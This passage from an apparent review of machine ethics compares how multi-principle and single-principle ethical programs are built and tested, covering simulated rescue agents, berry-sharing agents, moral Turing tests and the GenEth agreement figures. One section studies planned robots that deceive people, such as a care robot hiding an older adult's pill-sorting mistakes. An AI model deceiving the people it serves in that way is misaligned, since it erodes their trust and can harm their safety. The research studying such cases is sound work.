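The simplest method is to rank the principles. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), the highest-ranked principle that applies to a situation determines the decision. The paper leaves conflicts between equally ranked principles to future research. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) has an example in which stealing insulin is better under a utilitarian theory and waiting is better under an absolutist one. No plan is best under both, so the program uses the ranking to choose. If the theories rank equally, it needs another way to choose.

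Takeshita and colleagues use a kind of weighted vote called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Each available action gets a score under each theory. The program divides a theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, so that no theory dominates because its numbers are larger. It then multiplies the results by the designer's confidence in each theory and adds them up for each action. Takeshita and colleagues gave three theories equal weight because philosophers support them about equally.

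Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much is at stake. Suppose the robot can call the nurse or wait. If the resident refuses a heart drug, calling scores 100 and waiting 0 under the utilitarian theory. If the resident refuses a vitamin, the scores are 1 and 0. The standard deviations are 50 and 0.5, so after the division, calling scores 2 and waiting 0 in both cases. The utilitarian theory therefore has no more influence when a life is in danger than when the resident is missing a vitamin. The inventors of the method wanted to measure the spread over a broad range of representative actions, which would avoid this problem. Takeshita and colleagues found such a range too difficult to choose and used only the actions under consideration.

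Other designers, such as the Andersons with MedEthEx and GenEth, have a program learn priorities from cases. This is less arbitrary than picking an order or weights, but it helps little where ethicists disagree.

Every method requires the designer to make choices. Even a utilitarian program, which has only one principle, needs a scale that fixes how many mild pleasures outweigh a death. A fairer demand than avoiding choices is that the designer should be able to defend the procedure without referring to the answer she wants in the case at hand.

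### Song and Yeung's pluralist hybrid

Song and Yeung propose a procedure of this kind. A machine-learning program estimates the facts that moral rules depend on, such as how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. An explicit program then applies rules from several moral theories, treating no theory as superior. It chooses among the rules by a "principle of selection", under which a rule becomes active if and only if all the information it requires is available or easy to obtain and calculate.

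Different rules require different information. Utilitarian maximization requires the probability of every outcome and a number for how good each would be. A "satisficing" version, which accepts any action whose results are good enough, requires only a threshold. Maximin requires knowing which action has the least bad worst outcome, and a rule against lying requires knowing only whether a statement is a lie. Song and Yeung expect that full utilitarian calculations will rarely be possible and that the system will therefore mostly use less demanding rules.

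It makes sense for a robot not to apply a rule to figures it has guessed, but information that is easy to obtain is not necessarily more important morally. Song and Yeung acknowledge that an autonomous weapon might have the information for a utilitarian calculation and sacrifice a few civilians to save a larger number of soldiers. They reply that any single principle carries similar risks and that such calculations are seldom accurate in war. Better sensors and predictions would weaken that reply. Similarly, an update that improved a care robot's estimates of harm could make it start applying a utilitarian rule even though nothing about the residents had changed.

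The principle of selection can also activate two rules that disagree. Suppose a resident refuses a pill and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The worst outcome of keeping quiet is serious illness, and the worst outcome of telling the nurse is an annoyed resident. Maximin therefore favours telling the nurse, but a confidentiality rule forbids it. The robot has the information it needs to apply both rules, and the model has no further step for choosing between them.

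Song and Yeung accept that such conflicts will occur but expect different rules to agree often. They argue that deontology and maximin both oppose pushing the man off the bridge. Maximin opposes it because six people die at worst if he is pushed and fails to stop the tram, while five die at worst if he is not pushed. The two rules agree here only because he might fail. If he were certain to stop the tram, pushing him would cause one death at worst, and maximin would favour it.

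They present the model as a tentative recommendation that still needs testing. They prefer it to the Andersons' method partly because they think a learned ranking of duties would be opaque, but people can read the Andersons' rules.

### Is a pluralist system really monist?

Some monists argue that a weighted set of principles is really a single principle. Suppose a care robot earns 10 points for finishing its round on time and loses 3 for revealing a resident's medicines to a visitor. It will reveal them if it needs to do so to finish on time, because it is maximizing a single total. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) similarly points out that adding ethical rewards to an agent's ordinary ones puts different goals on one numerical scale and allows implicit comparisons between them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns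 that, under some methods, an agent may break a moral principle when doing so brings a much larger reward.

This is a good objection to some designs, but it does not rule out pluralism. Any consistent ranking of a finite list of actions can be written as a single column of numbers, including a ranking in which no amount of convenience outweighs privacy. You cannot tell from the numbers alone whether one principle or several produced them. If the designer set every weight by how much each duty contributes to happiness, the system is utilitarian, but if she had separate reasons for caring about privacy and punctuality, the total only records her decisions.

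Yaacov has a different objection, which is that pluralist systems in machine ethics, including Song and Yeung's, are in effect monist because they apply only one moral perspective to each decision. This is true of Song and Yeung's model when only one rule is active. But Yaacov also makes the objection to MedEthEx, whose rule can require minimum values for harm, benefit and autonomy at the same time.

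The most worrying objection for anyone testing these systems is that a designer can decide on almost any verdict first and then weight the principles to produce it. Suppose that, compared with waiting, calling the nurse scores 2 points higher on preventing harm and 2 points lower on autonomy. With weights of 2 for harm and 1 for autonomy, the robot calls the nurse (4 − 2 = 2). If the weights are reversed, it waits (2 − 4 = −2).

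No set of positive weights can favour an action that is worse on every principle. But in a real dilemma, each option is better in some way, so this limit only excludes easy cases. Monists can adjust their systems too, for instance by changing how much disutility a utilitarian program assigns to a harmless lie, though pluralists have more to adjust. The remedy for both is to settle on the principles and weights before testing them on new cases.

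### Five agents in a rescue simulation

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons, using five agents built for a simulated search-and-rescue task. A user assigns each agent one victim to save, and the agents differ in when they will depart from that assignment for moral reasons.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue |
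|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each scenario was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares and a safe haven in one corner. The hazards stood for dangers such as fire, smoke and flooding. An agent had to reach a victim within 45 units of time and could carry two at once. It considered an extra rescue only if the victim was within five squares. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios at random and ran all five agents on every one.

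#### The acceptance rules

The agents that stop for other victims calculate a utility for the present state, s, and for the state after a detour, s′, in which they have reached the other victim and picked them up:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Their rules for accepting a detour are:

- Utilitarian: U(s′) > U(s)
- Utilitarian-deontic: Allowed and U(s′) > U(s)
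- Dutiful: Allowed and CanStillSucceed and U(s′) > U(s)

"Allowed" means the extra victim is not in a hazard zone. "CanStillSucceed" means the agent could still reach the assigned victim in time after the detour. The dutiful agent may also make only one extra rescue per mission. The deontic agent never makes detours for other victims, but it replaces its next move if another possible move leads to a preferable state, here one outside the hazards.

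In one example, the user assigns a victim called John. The utilitarian agent meets Sheila on the way, stops for her, and misses John's deadline. The utilitarian-deontic agent also stops for Sheila and misses the deadline, though it takes a route that avoids the hazards. The dutiful agent works out that John would die if it stopped for Sheila, so it saves him first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

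#### The results

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the assigned rescue, how many victims it saved, how long the mission took, and how often it entered a hazard zone, which counted as a norm violation. They ran the scenarios under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard square took 6 units of time instead of 1. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a violation.

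| Agent | Assigned rescues completed, no time penalty | Assigned rescues completed, with time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 1.000 | 0.726 |
| Utilitarian | 0.633 | Lowest of the five |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 0.507 | Low, but above the utilitarian |
| Deontic | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| Dutiful | 0.811 | 0.812 |

Without the time penalty, adding a second principle lowered success on the assigned task. Adding the hazard rule to the utilitarian agent reduced the share of assigned rescues it completed from 63.3% to 50.7%. Adding utilitarian detours to the deontic agent caused a larger drop, from 81.1% to 50.7%. The dutiful agent, which adds commitment to the task, completed 81.1%. It also saved more people than the utilitarian-deontic agent, an average of 1.540 victims compared with 1.361, and neither agent entered a hazard zone.

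The time penalty changed part of this pattern. The hazard rule now helped the utilitarian agent complete its assignment, because going round a hazard was often quicker than going through it. For the same reason, the deontic agent did better than the amoral one, even though the amoral agent only pursued the assigned victim. The utilitarian agent had the most norm violations and the longest missions. The dutiful agent saved the most victims and took much less time than the utilitarian or utilitarian-deontic agent.

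These results suggest that more principles are not necessarily better. Two principles did worse than one on the assigned task, and three did as well as one. Performance depended on whether the set included a reason to keep an earlier commitment, which Ross would have called a duty of fidelity.

#### How much do they support pluralism?

The utilitarian agent calculates utility only up to the moment when it picks up the extra victim, so it ignores John's death if his deadline passes later. Suppose Sheila is five steps away with no hazards in between. The agent adds 50 for carrying her and subtracts 5 for time, so it picks her up for a gain of 45. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would subtract another 100 for John's death. With the time penalty, the dutiful agent saved more people than the utilitarian agent, which suggests that the utilitarian agent failed at its own aim of doing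 the most good.

The dutiful agent's advantage may therefore come from planning rather than from the extra ethical principle. "CanStillSucceed" is the only condition in the three acceptance rules that concerns anything beyond the detour. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the utilitarian agent the same ability to predict whether each victim would survive. If it then performed as well as the dutiful agent, the extra principle would explain little of the improvement.

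Two of the scores also follow largely from the set-up. No two squares on the grid are more than 38 steps apart and the deadline was 45 steps, so the amoral agent was bound to succeed every time once hazards added no time. The hazard zones covered about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps, and the deontic and dutiful agents failed in about 19% of missions. Most of these failures probably happened because the assigned victim was inside a hazard zone, which the agent would not enter.

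If so, avoiding all norm violations has a serious drawback. People expect firefighters to enter burning buildings, and many would prefer the amoral agent, which saved the assigned victim every time, to a dutiful agent that left somebody in the smoke. The experiment cannot settle this because no person judged the agents' behaviour. Each measure also corresponds to one of the agents' rules. Utilitarian detours are meant to increase the number of victims saved, the hazard rule to prevent norm violations, and the commitment rule to ensure the assigned rescue. Only the dutiful agent has rules for all three, so it is unsurprising that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found it had the best overall balance.

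### Agents that share berries

In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) compared learning agents that use a single principle with agents that combine several. The agents move around a grid, gather berries, eat them and throw them to one another. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful, so some agents are richer.

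After each action, an agent receives a signal for each of its principles, based on whether the action made things better, worse or no different. The utilitarian signal depends on the group's total well-being, the maximin signal on the worst-off member, and the egalitarian signal on the differences between members. The combined agents, called PriENE, average the three signals and add the result to their ordinary reward. If each signal can be +1, 0 or −1, giving a berry to the poorest agent might score +1 for maximin, +1 for egalitarianism and 0 for utilitarianism, an average of 0.67.

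| Measure | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries | 35.48 | 42.9 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.0 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Length of run | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.2 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

The combined agents came first or second on every measure except the largest individual share. But their two first places were very narrow, and Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and give no margins of error. The more important result is probably that PriENE had nearly the highest total and a fairly high minimum, while the egalitarian agents had a higher minimum but the lowest total.

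As in the rescue experiment, the single-principle agents did not do very well by their own principles. The utilitarian agents did not gather the most berries in total, and the poorest maximin agent was barely better off than the poorest egoist. A group that followed utilitarianism perfectly would gather at least as many berries as any other group, so the experiment compares imperfectly trained agents. Averaging several signals may simply make learning easier.

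### Three theories against common sense

To compare three theories, Takeshita and colleagues trained a separate language model on examples for each one. They then tested the models on short descriptions of actions that people had labelled right or wrong by common sense rather than by any of the theories.

| Model | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
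| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

This is better evidence for pluralism, since the combination beat the best single theory by 5.2 percentage points. But combining several imperfect models often improves accuracy whatever they have learned, because the others can outvote one model's mistakes. If three models with these scores made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. Pluralists can reply that the models make different mistakes because they follow different theories. Researchers could test this by combining three models trained separately on the same theory. If accuracy rose just as much, differences between the theories would not explain the gain.

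The models also learned only rough versions of the theories. For example, the people who wrote the utilitarian examples considered one person's well-being rather than that of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues did not test dilemmas, where the theories would be most likely to disagree. Their language models date from 2023 or earlier, but tests of newer models would need the same control.

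### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would give every system the same amount of tuning and test it on the same cases, which the designers had not seen. It would judge the results by a standard independent of the principles. None of the three experiments does all of this.

| Requirement | Rescue agents | Berry agents | Three theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases | Yes | Same environment | Yes |
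| Independent standard | No | Mostly no | Yes, common-sense labels |
| Unseen cases | Random scenarios, but no separate test set | No separate test reported | Yes |
| Equal tuning | Only the dutiful agent plans beyond a detour | Not reported | Only the utilitarian model's threshold used common-sense examples |

For a care robot, researchers could collect several hundred real cases in which residents refused medicine. Before any program ran, residents, nurses and ethicists who had not helped design any of the systems would decide which responses were acceptable. The designers could tune their systems on half the cases, and the researchers would keep the other half hidden until the end.

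The test should include each principle alone, the full set, and the set with one principle removed at a time. If removing the autonomy principle made no difference, for example, the system would not need it for this job. All the programs should have the same facts, possible actions and ability to predict results. Otherwise, a better planner could look like a better moral theory, as may have happened in the rescue simulation.

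Tuning is harder to equalize because a set of principles has more weights to adjust. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) criticizes an existing method for norm-following agents because it sets weights by trial and error. A designer who tries fifty combinations for the pluralist system and one scale for the utilitarian system gives the pluralist system an unfair advantage. The researchers could allow each system the same number of attempts and publish them all.

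Researchers should also report separately on cases where the principles disagree, because those are the cases that matter for choosing between programs. If a utilitarian program and a pluralist one give the same answer in 90% of refusals, their overall scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points, even if one is right in every remaining case.

A monist could still say that the judges' intuitions are wrong. The researchers could reduce this problem by having judges give reasons, hear objections and then reconsider, and by asking residents some weeks later whether they were glad the robot had called the nurse. A committed utilitarian might still reject the judges' verdicts, but would have to explain why the residents' later views should count for so little.

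## How closely do machine judgements match human ethical judgements?

Researchers often evaluate a machine's ethical judgements by comparing them with people's, and the result depends on which people they ask. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) set two standards for a robot: whether ethics experts would endorse what it does, and whether it acts as the average person would in similar circumstances.

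A robot can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose a care-home resident refuses her pill and most carers would hide it in her pudding to avoid an argument. A robot that did the same would match average behaviour, but few ethicists would endorse the deception.

People also do not always want for themselves what they approve of in general. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, cite research in which people generally approved of self-driving cars that would kill one person to save five, but would not want to ride in one. The answer designers get would therefore depend on whether they ask what cars should do or which car people would use.

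### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) in which the questions are about morality. They suggested that a machine that passed would qualify as morally intelligent under some definitions.

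A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person, since the judge might identify the machine by the quality of its answers. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral. The machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the person's.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, prefer the comparative test because people are fallible and robots ought to do better. They want it to establish which agent is "unfailingly" more moral across a set of situations, which is much stricter than requiring a higher average. Suppose judges compare a robot with a nurse in 100 cases where a resident refuses medicine, and prefer the robot's response in 99. In the last case, the robot holds the resident down and forces the pill into her mouth. The robot is preferred far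 more often, but no care home should keep it, so a comparative test also needs a limit on how bad the worst response may be.

Both versions judge a machine by what it does, and many philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and Kant cared about the reason for an action. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm reply that we can only observe performance when we judge other people, so it is reasonable to judge robots the same way. But they accept Drew McDermott's distinction between reasoning about ethics and making a genuine ethical decision. A person making such a decision feels a conflict between duty and self-interest and could choose self-interest, whereas a robot can pass the test without feeling that conflict.

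Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also expect any pass to be limited to the setting the designers had in mind, and think it will always be possible to find a case outside that setting in which the robot fails. The logician Arthur Prior wrote in 1949 that people could infer their obligations automatically if they had complete knowledge of the situation and the relevant moral rules, which they never have. A robot also has only a partial description of these, so a care robot that passes on questions about medicines could still fail on questions about visitors.

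### Is imitation the right target?

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is not sufficient for evaluating an autonomous system's behaviour, because it relies on imitation and a machine can resemble people without acting well. They recommend verification instead, with designers making the system transparent and having it represent its decisions explicitly in terms of norms, so that others can check how it decides.

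Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that versions of the test measure conversation rather than morally significant actions. A care robot might explain well why nobody should ignore a resident's call for help, then drive past the door of a resident who is calling. This is a strong objection to a test that consists only of talk, but researchers can give judges a record of what the robot did. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm already describe the moral Turing test as a way to evaluate actions rather than skill with words.

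The objection about imitation is more serious. If most carers talk over residents' heads, a robot that did the same would be hard to distinguish from them but would still be behaving badly. The comparative test avoids this problem because a judge can prefer the more respectful robot, although a judge who shares the carers' habits may see nothing wrong with the behaviour.

Verification also has a limit, since proving that a robot follows its norms doesn't show that people chose the right ones. Comparing the robot's decisions with people's judgements is one way to find bad norms, so the two methods work better together. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) makes a related complaint about Arnold and Scheutz. They criticise the test and discuss value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on human values, without connecting the two, which makes the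 test seem irrelevant to alignment.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) argues that the test is a good sufficiency test, meaning that a machine that passes can act morally. A machine that fails might still be able to act morally, for example if it is recognisable only because its answers are better than a person's. It is difficult to decide how much a machine must do to pass. Ten good answers about medicines are weak evidence of how it would act during a fire, so a convincing test would need many kinds of situation, including some unfamiliar to the machine.

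### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons used their Ethical Turing Test to evaluate the principles that GenEth had learned from ethicists' cases. In this test, which involves no conversation, the machine and an ethicist each choose the preferable action in the same dilemmas, and the researchers count the matches. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, although the Andersons set no exact threshold.

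The questions came from four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take over from the driver. There must have been 28 questions altogether, not 28 in each domain as the paper describes, because the five ethicists gave 140 answers in total.

| Ethicist | Disagreements with the system | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 0 of 28 | 100% |
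| Second | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Third | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Fourth | 4 of 28 | 86% |
| Fifth | 7 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 17 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outsiders | 17 of 112 | 85% |

The project's ethicist helped build the principles, so 85% is the fairer figure. If each question offered two actions, as GenEth's dilemmas do, random guessing would match about half the answers.

With these ethicists, an agreement rate of 85% or 88% left no room for improvement. Anderson and Anderson report that the majority sided with the system on every question, so no other set of 28 answers could have matched more of the ethicists' choices. The remaining 12% comes entirely from the ethicists' disagreements with each other.

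According to the published totals, the respondents were unanimous on 17 questions and divided on 11. They gave 17 dissenting answers in all, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five one.

| Number of questions | Votes for and against the system | Without the project's ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 to 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

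Based on these votes, pairs of the five ethicists agreed with each other on an average of 80% of the questions, less often than the ethicists agreed with GenEth. In this limited sense, no answers could have represented the group better than GenEth's.

Anderson and Anderson also believe that the majorities show a consensus among the ethicists, which is much harder to accept. On six of the 28 questions the vote was three to two, which is not a consensus, and the four outsiders were evenly divided. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. By that rule, a machine should perhaps leave at least those six decisions to a person, including some that it got right according to the test.

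GenEth had also learned its principles from 17 of the 28 test cases. On those cases, a principle is bound to give the answer it learned, so the outsiders' responses show whether they accept the project's verdicts. Only the other 11 test whether the principle gives acceptable answers in new cases. The overall match of 88% is compatible with a match of 69% on the new cases, if all the disagreements were about them, or 100%, if none were.

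One of the new questions concerned a driver who is mildly exceeding the speed limit. Suppose mild speeding violates the duty to keep to the limit by 1 point, half as much as the extreme speeding in the training case. Taking over then has a differential of 2 for the speed limit and −2 for autonomy. One clause of the published principle requires only a differential of 1 for the speed limit and no great loss in preventing harm, so the car should take control. If the system gave this answer, at least three of the five ethicists agreed with it. Many motorists would disagree, so a survey of motorists could give the same principle a much lower score.

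Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would improve the result. This is reasonable if an ethicist disagreed because she imagined a fact that the question left out. But rewording could also make the test too easy. If a question mentions only the features that GenEth uses, the ethicist has less opportunity to point out that GenEth has missed one.

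### Experts and lay people on deception by robots

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner planned to use both of their standards in one project, based at Georgia Tech and Penn State. Their program would apply several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's duties. It would then use a model of moral emotions, such as guilt and empathy, to determine which should prevail in the situation.

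The formula for empathy is

empathy = a × (β − θ)

where β is how strongly the situation tends to arouse empathy, θ is the robot's threshold and a, between 0 and 1, is how necessary an empathetic response is. Suppose a robot is playing a board game with a child. With a threshold of 0.3 and a necessity of 0.5, a child in tears (β = 0.8) would produce an empathy level of 0.25, and a mildly disappointed one (β = 0.4) a level of 0.05. These numbers are invented. A real designer would have to justify them, and would also have to decide whether strong empathy should favour the theory that lets the child win or the one that forbids the pretence.

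The researchers chose two tasks in which deception might help the person deceived:

- A robot plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose, depending on how the child seems to feel.
- A robot teaches an older adult to sort pills into an organiser and could hide mistakes to reduce frustration, at some cost to safety.

The plan was to record people's decisions as a baseline, then compare each theory on its own with the combined program. The robots were to be a humanoid called Pepper and two smaller ones, Nao and Milo.

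*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) describes two surveys about these tasks. In one, ordinary adults gave their own ethical choices, which the researchers call "folk morality". In the other, ethics experts applied several formal ethical frameworks to each scenario. According to Borenstein, the purpose was to determine when deception might be appropriate.

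This design makes the two sets of answers hard to compare. An adult who accepts letting the child win is giving her own opinion, while an expert who reports that Kant's ethics forbids it may think Kant was wrong. If the answers differ, the cause could be the experts' knowledge or the fact that the two groups were asked different questions. A third survey, in which the experts gave their own verdicts, would separate these explanations and be closer to the project's first standard, what experts would endorse.

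The second standard concerns what people do, so the surveys don't quite measure it either. Someone may say that lying to an older adult about her pills is wrong and still tell her "nearly right" when three compartments are mixed up. The planned recordings of human decisions would be better evidence of what people do. People who read about a robot's white lie are also in a different position from the woman who discovers that it has been lying to her for a month.

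The kind of deception probably matters too. Later work at Georgia Tech considers a swimming teacher who encourages a child to jump by promising to catch them, without intending to. The child finds out immediately, whereas the pill-sorting robot could deceive someone repeatedly without her noticing. A single survey result about "deception" would be a poor guide to both cases.

### Do people hold robots to the same norms?

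A designer who copies human decisions assumes that people want a robot to do what a person should do. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice the one person, and blamed the robot more if it did not.

Wasielewska (2021), by contrast, found that robots and humans received a similar amount of blame overall. The two results are compatible because people could blame a robot more than a human for letting several people die and less for killing one, and these differences would cancel out in the total. Wasielewska also thinks that results differ partly because experiments use different kinds of tasks.

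Her participants' answers pose a problem for robots that follow Asimov's laws, such as those Winfield and his colleagues tested. She concludes that robots should protect themselves and obey people, as the laws require, but should be able to hurt a human in some situations, which the highest-ranked law forbids.

If people apply different norms to robots, a robot that perfectly copied a good nurse might still be a bad care robot. A nurse who has known a resident for years can tease her into taking her pill, but the same words from a machine may feel like manipulation. Researchers should therefore ask what a robot ought to do in a situation, rather than assume it should do what a nurse would.

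### A language model takes the test

Aharoni and colleagues believed they were the first to test the moral Turing test and its comparative version systematically. They used GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers wrote down ten actions. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each action, they paired GPT-4's explanation of why it was or was not wrong with a university student's. They chose the best human explanations from those written by 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, but used GPT-4's first response each time, with a limit of 600 characters.

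The researchers analysed answers from 286 American adults, who went through the pairs of explanations twice. The first time, they compared the quality of the explanations without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that it had. The second time, the researchers told them that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them which one.

For each quality, the score could run from −10, if a participant preferred the student every time, to +10 for preferring GPT-4 every time.

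| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | +2.96 |
| More rational | +2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | +2.10 |
| More trustworthy | +1.54 |
| More virtuous | +1.17 |
| Fairer | +1.12 |
| Written by a better person | +1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

A participant who agreed more with GPT-4 in five pairs, agreed more with the student in three, and had no preference in two would score +2. (The signs are reversed from the original.) GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but its lead was moderate.

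In the second round, participants picked out the computer's text 71% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 58% for an explanation about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary test but passed the comparative one, the combination that Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that participants recognised it by the length of its texts. GPT-4's texts were 25% longer on average (405 characters against 324), and 70% of participants named length as a difference between the two sources. The same share named word choice. Repeating the experiment with texts of equal length would show how much length had contributed.

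The comparison was also with students writing a few sentences, not with ethicists or people who had thought hard about a problem. It gives little evidence of whether GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both call the robbery wrong, so participants could only choose between two explanations of the same verdict. A model might explain obvious wrongs very well and still choose badly when a resident's safety conflicts with her wishes.

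Aharoni and colleagues worried that people might accept harmful moral advice because a model expressed it well. Their participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, rating their willingness at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they preferred the model's explanations when they did not know the source, and people reading advice online may not know the source either.

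Later studies have compared verdicts in harder cases, including Ding and colleagues' trolley problems (2025) and Choi and colleagues' dilemmas with added compromises (2026). In the second study, similar overall averages would hide a large difference. Human writers wrote one set of compromises and GPT-5 wrote another. Models chose GPT-5's compromises twice as often as the human writers', while people chose both about equally often. Yet if the two sets counted equally, people would have chosen a compromise 61% of the time and models 61.5%.

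Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in 2026 that language models often changed their verdicts on everyday disputes when the researchers changed the format of the question. A model that agrees with most people in one format may therefore disagree with them in another. Researchers who report an agreement rate for a model should measure it in several formats and publish the lowest figure as well as the average.

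### From agreement to correctness

The Moral Machine Experiment is the largest attempt to find out what people want from an ethical machine. LaCroix describes it as an online game in which people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car crash. It had gathered nearly 40 million responses by the time the results were published in 2018. Participants tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

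One of its authors said the purpose was only to describe people's preferences, but three of them also used data from the experiment in a proposal for automating ethical decisions by a kind of vote. LaCroix objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A benchmark built from such data measures how closely a program agrees with the average participant, even if the result is called "ethical performance".

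Using the survey to decide how a machine should act assumes that whatever most people prefer is right. The experiment itself gives reason to doubt this. In some scenarios, people had to choose between characters of higher and lower social status, or between fitter and less fit characters. Even if a majority had favoured the rich, hardly anyone would conclude that a car should hit the poor. LaCroix adds that people with easy internet access were over-represented and that opinions about such dilemmas may change over time.

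Matching the majority's judgements can make a machine contradict itself. Suppose three carers all accept the rule that they should call the nurse if a missed dose is dangerous and the resident is too confused to decide for herself.

| Carer | Is the missed dose dangerous? | Is she too confused? | Call the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
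| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A robot that followed the majority on all three questions would judge that the dose is dangerous and that the resident is confused, but would not call the nurse. It would break a rule that every carer accepted and followed.

Expert opinion seems a better standard, because ethicists are more likely to have considered the objections to their views. How strongly their agreement supports a judgement depends on how reliable they are and whether they judge independently. If five ethicists each have a 70% chance of being right about a dilemma with two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the majority is no more reliable than one of them. If their mistakes are independent but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 32% of the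 time.

Nobody can measure these chances directly, since that would require a list of correct answers. Critics raised the same obstacle about training METHAD on ethics committees' verdicts, and software testers call it the oracle problem. Still, the calculation shows that agreement would be more impressive if ethicists from different traditions answered separately, gave their reasons, and faced cases on which their theories usually disagree.

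Comparing a machine's judgements with those of ethicists is more useful for finding faults than for proving the machine right. If all the ethicists would call the nurse when a patient refuses a heart drug and the robot does not, someone should check for a programming error or a missing fact before considering whether the robot is right. For the same reason, the Andersons can use the number of matches to compare successive versions of a principle, provided they use new cases.

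Lay people's judgements are also direct evidence of whether those who live with a robot will find it acceptable. If most residents say they would feel humiliated by a robot that reports every refusal, the designers have a reason to change it that they could not have learned from an ethicist. The residents could still be wrong about whether the robot should keep a dangerous refusal secret. And if a resident understands the risk and refuses her own pill, the robot may not insist just because most other people think she should take it.
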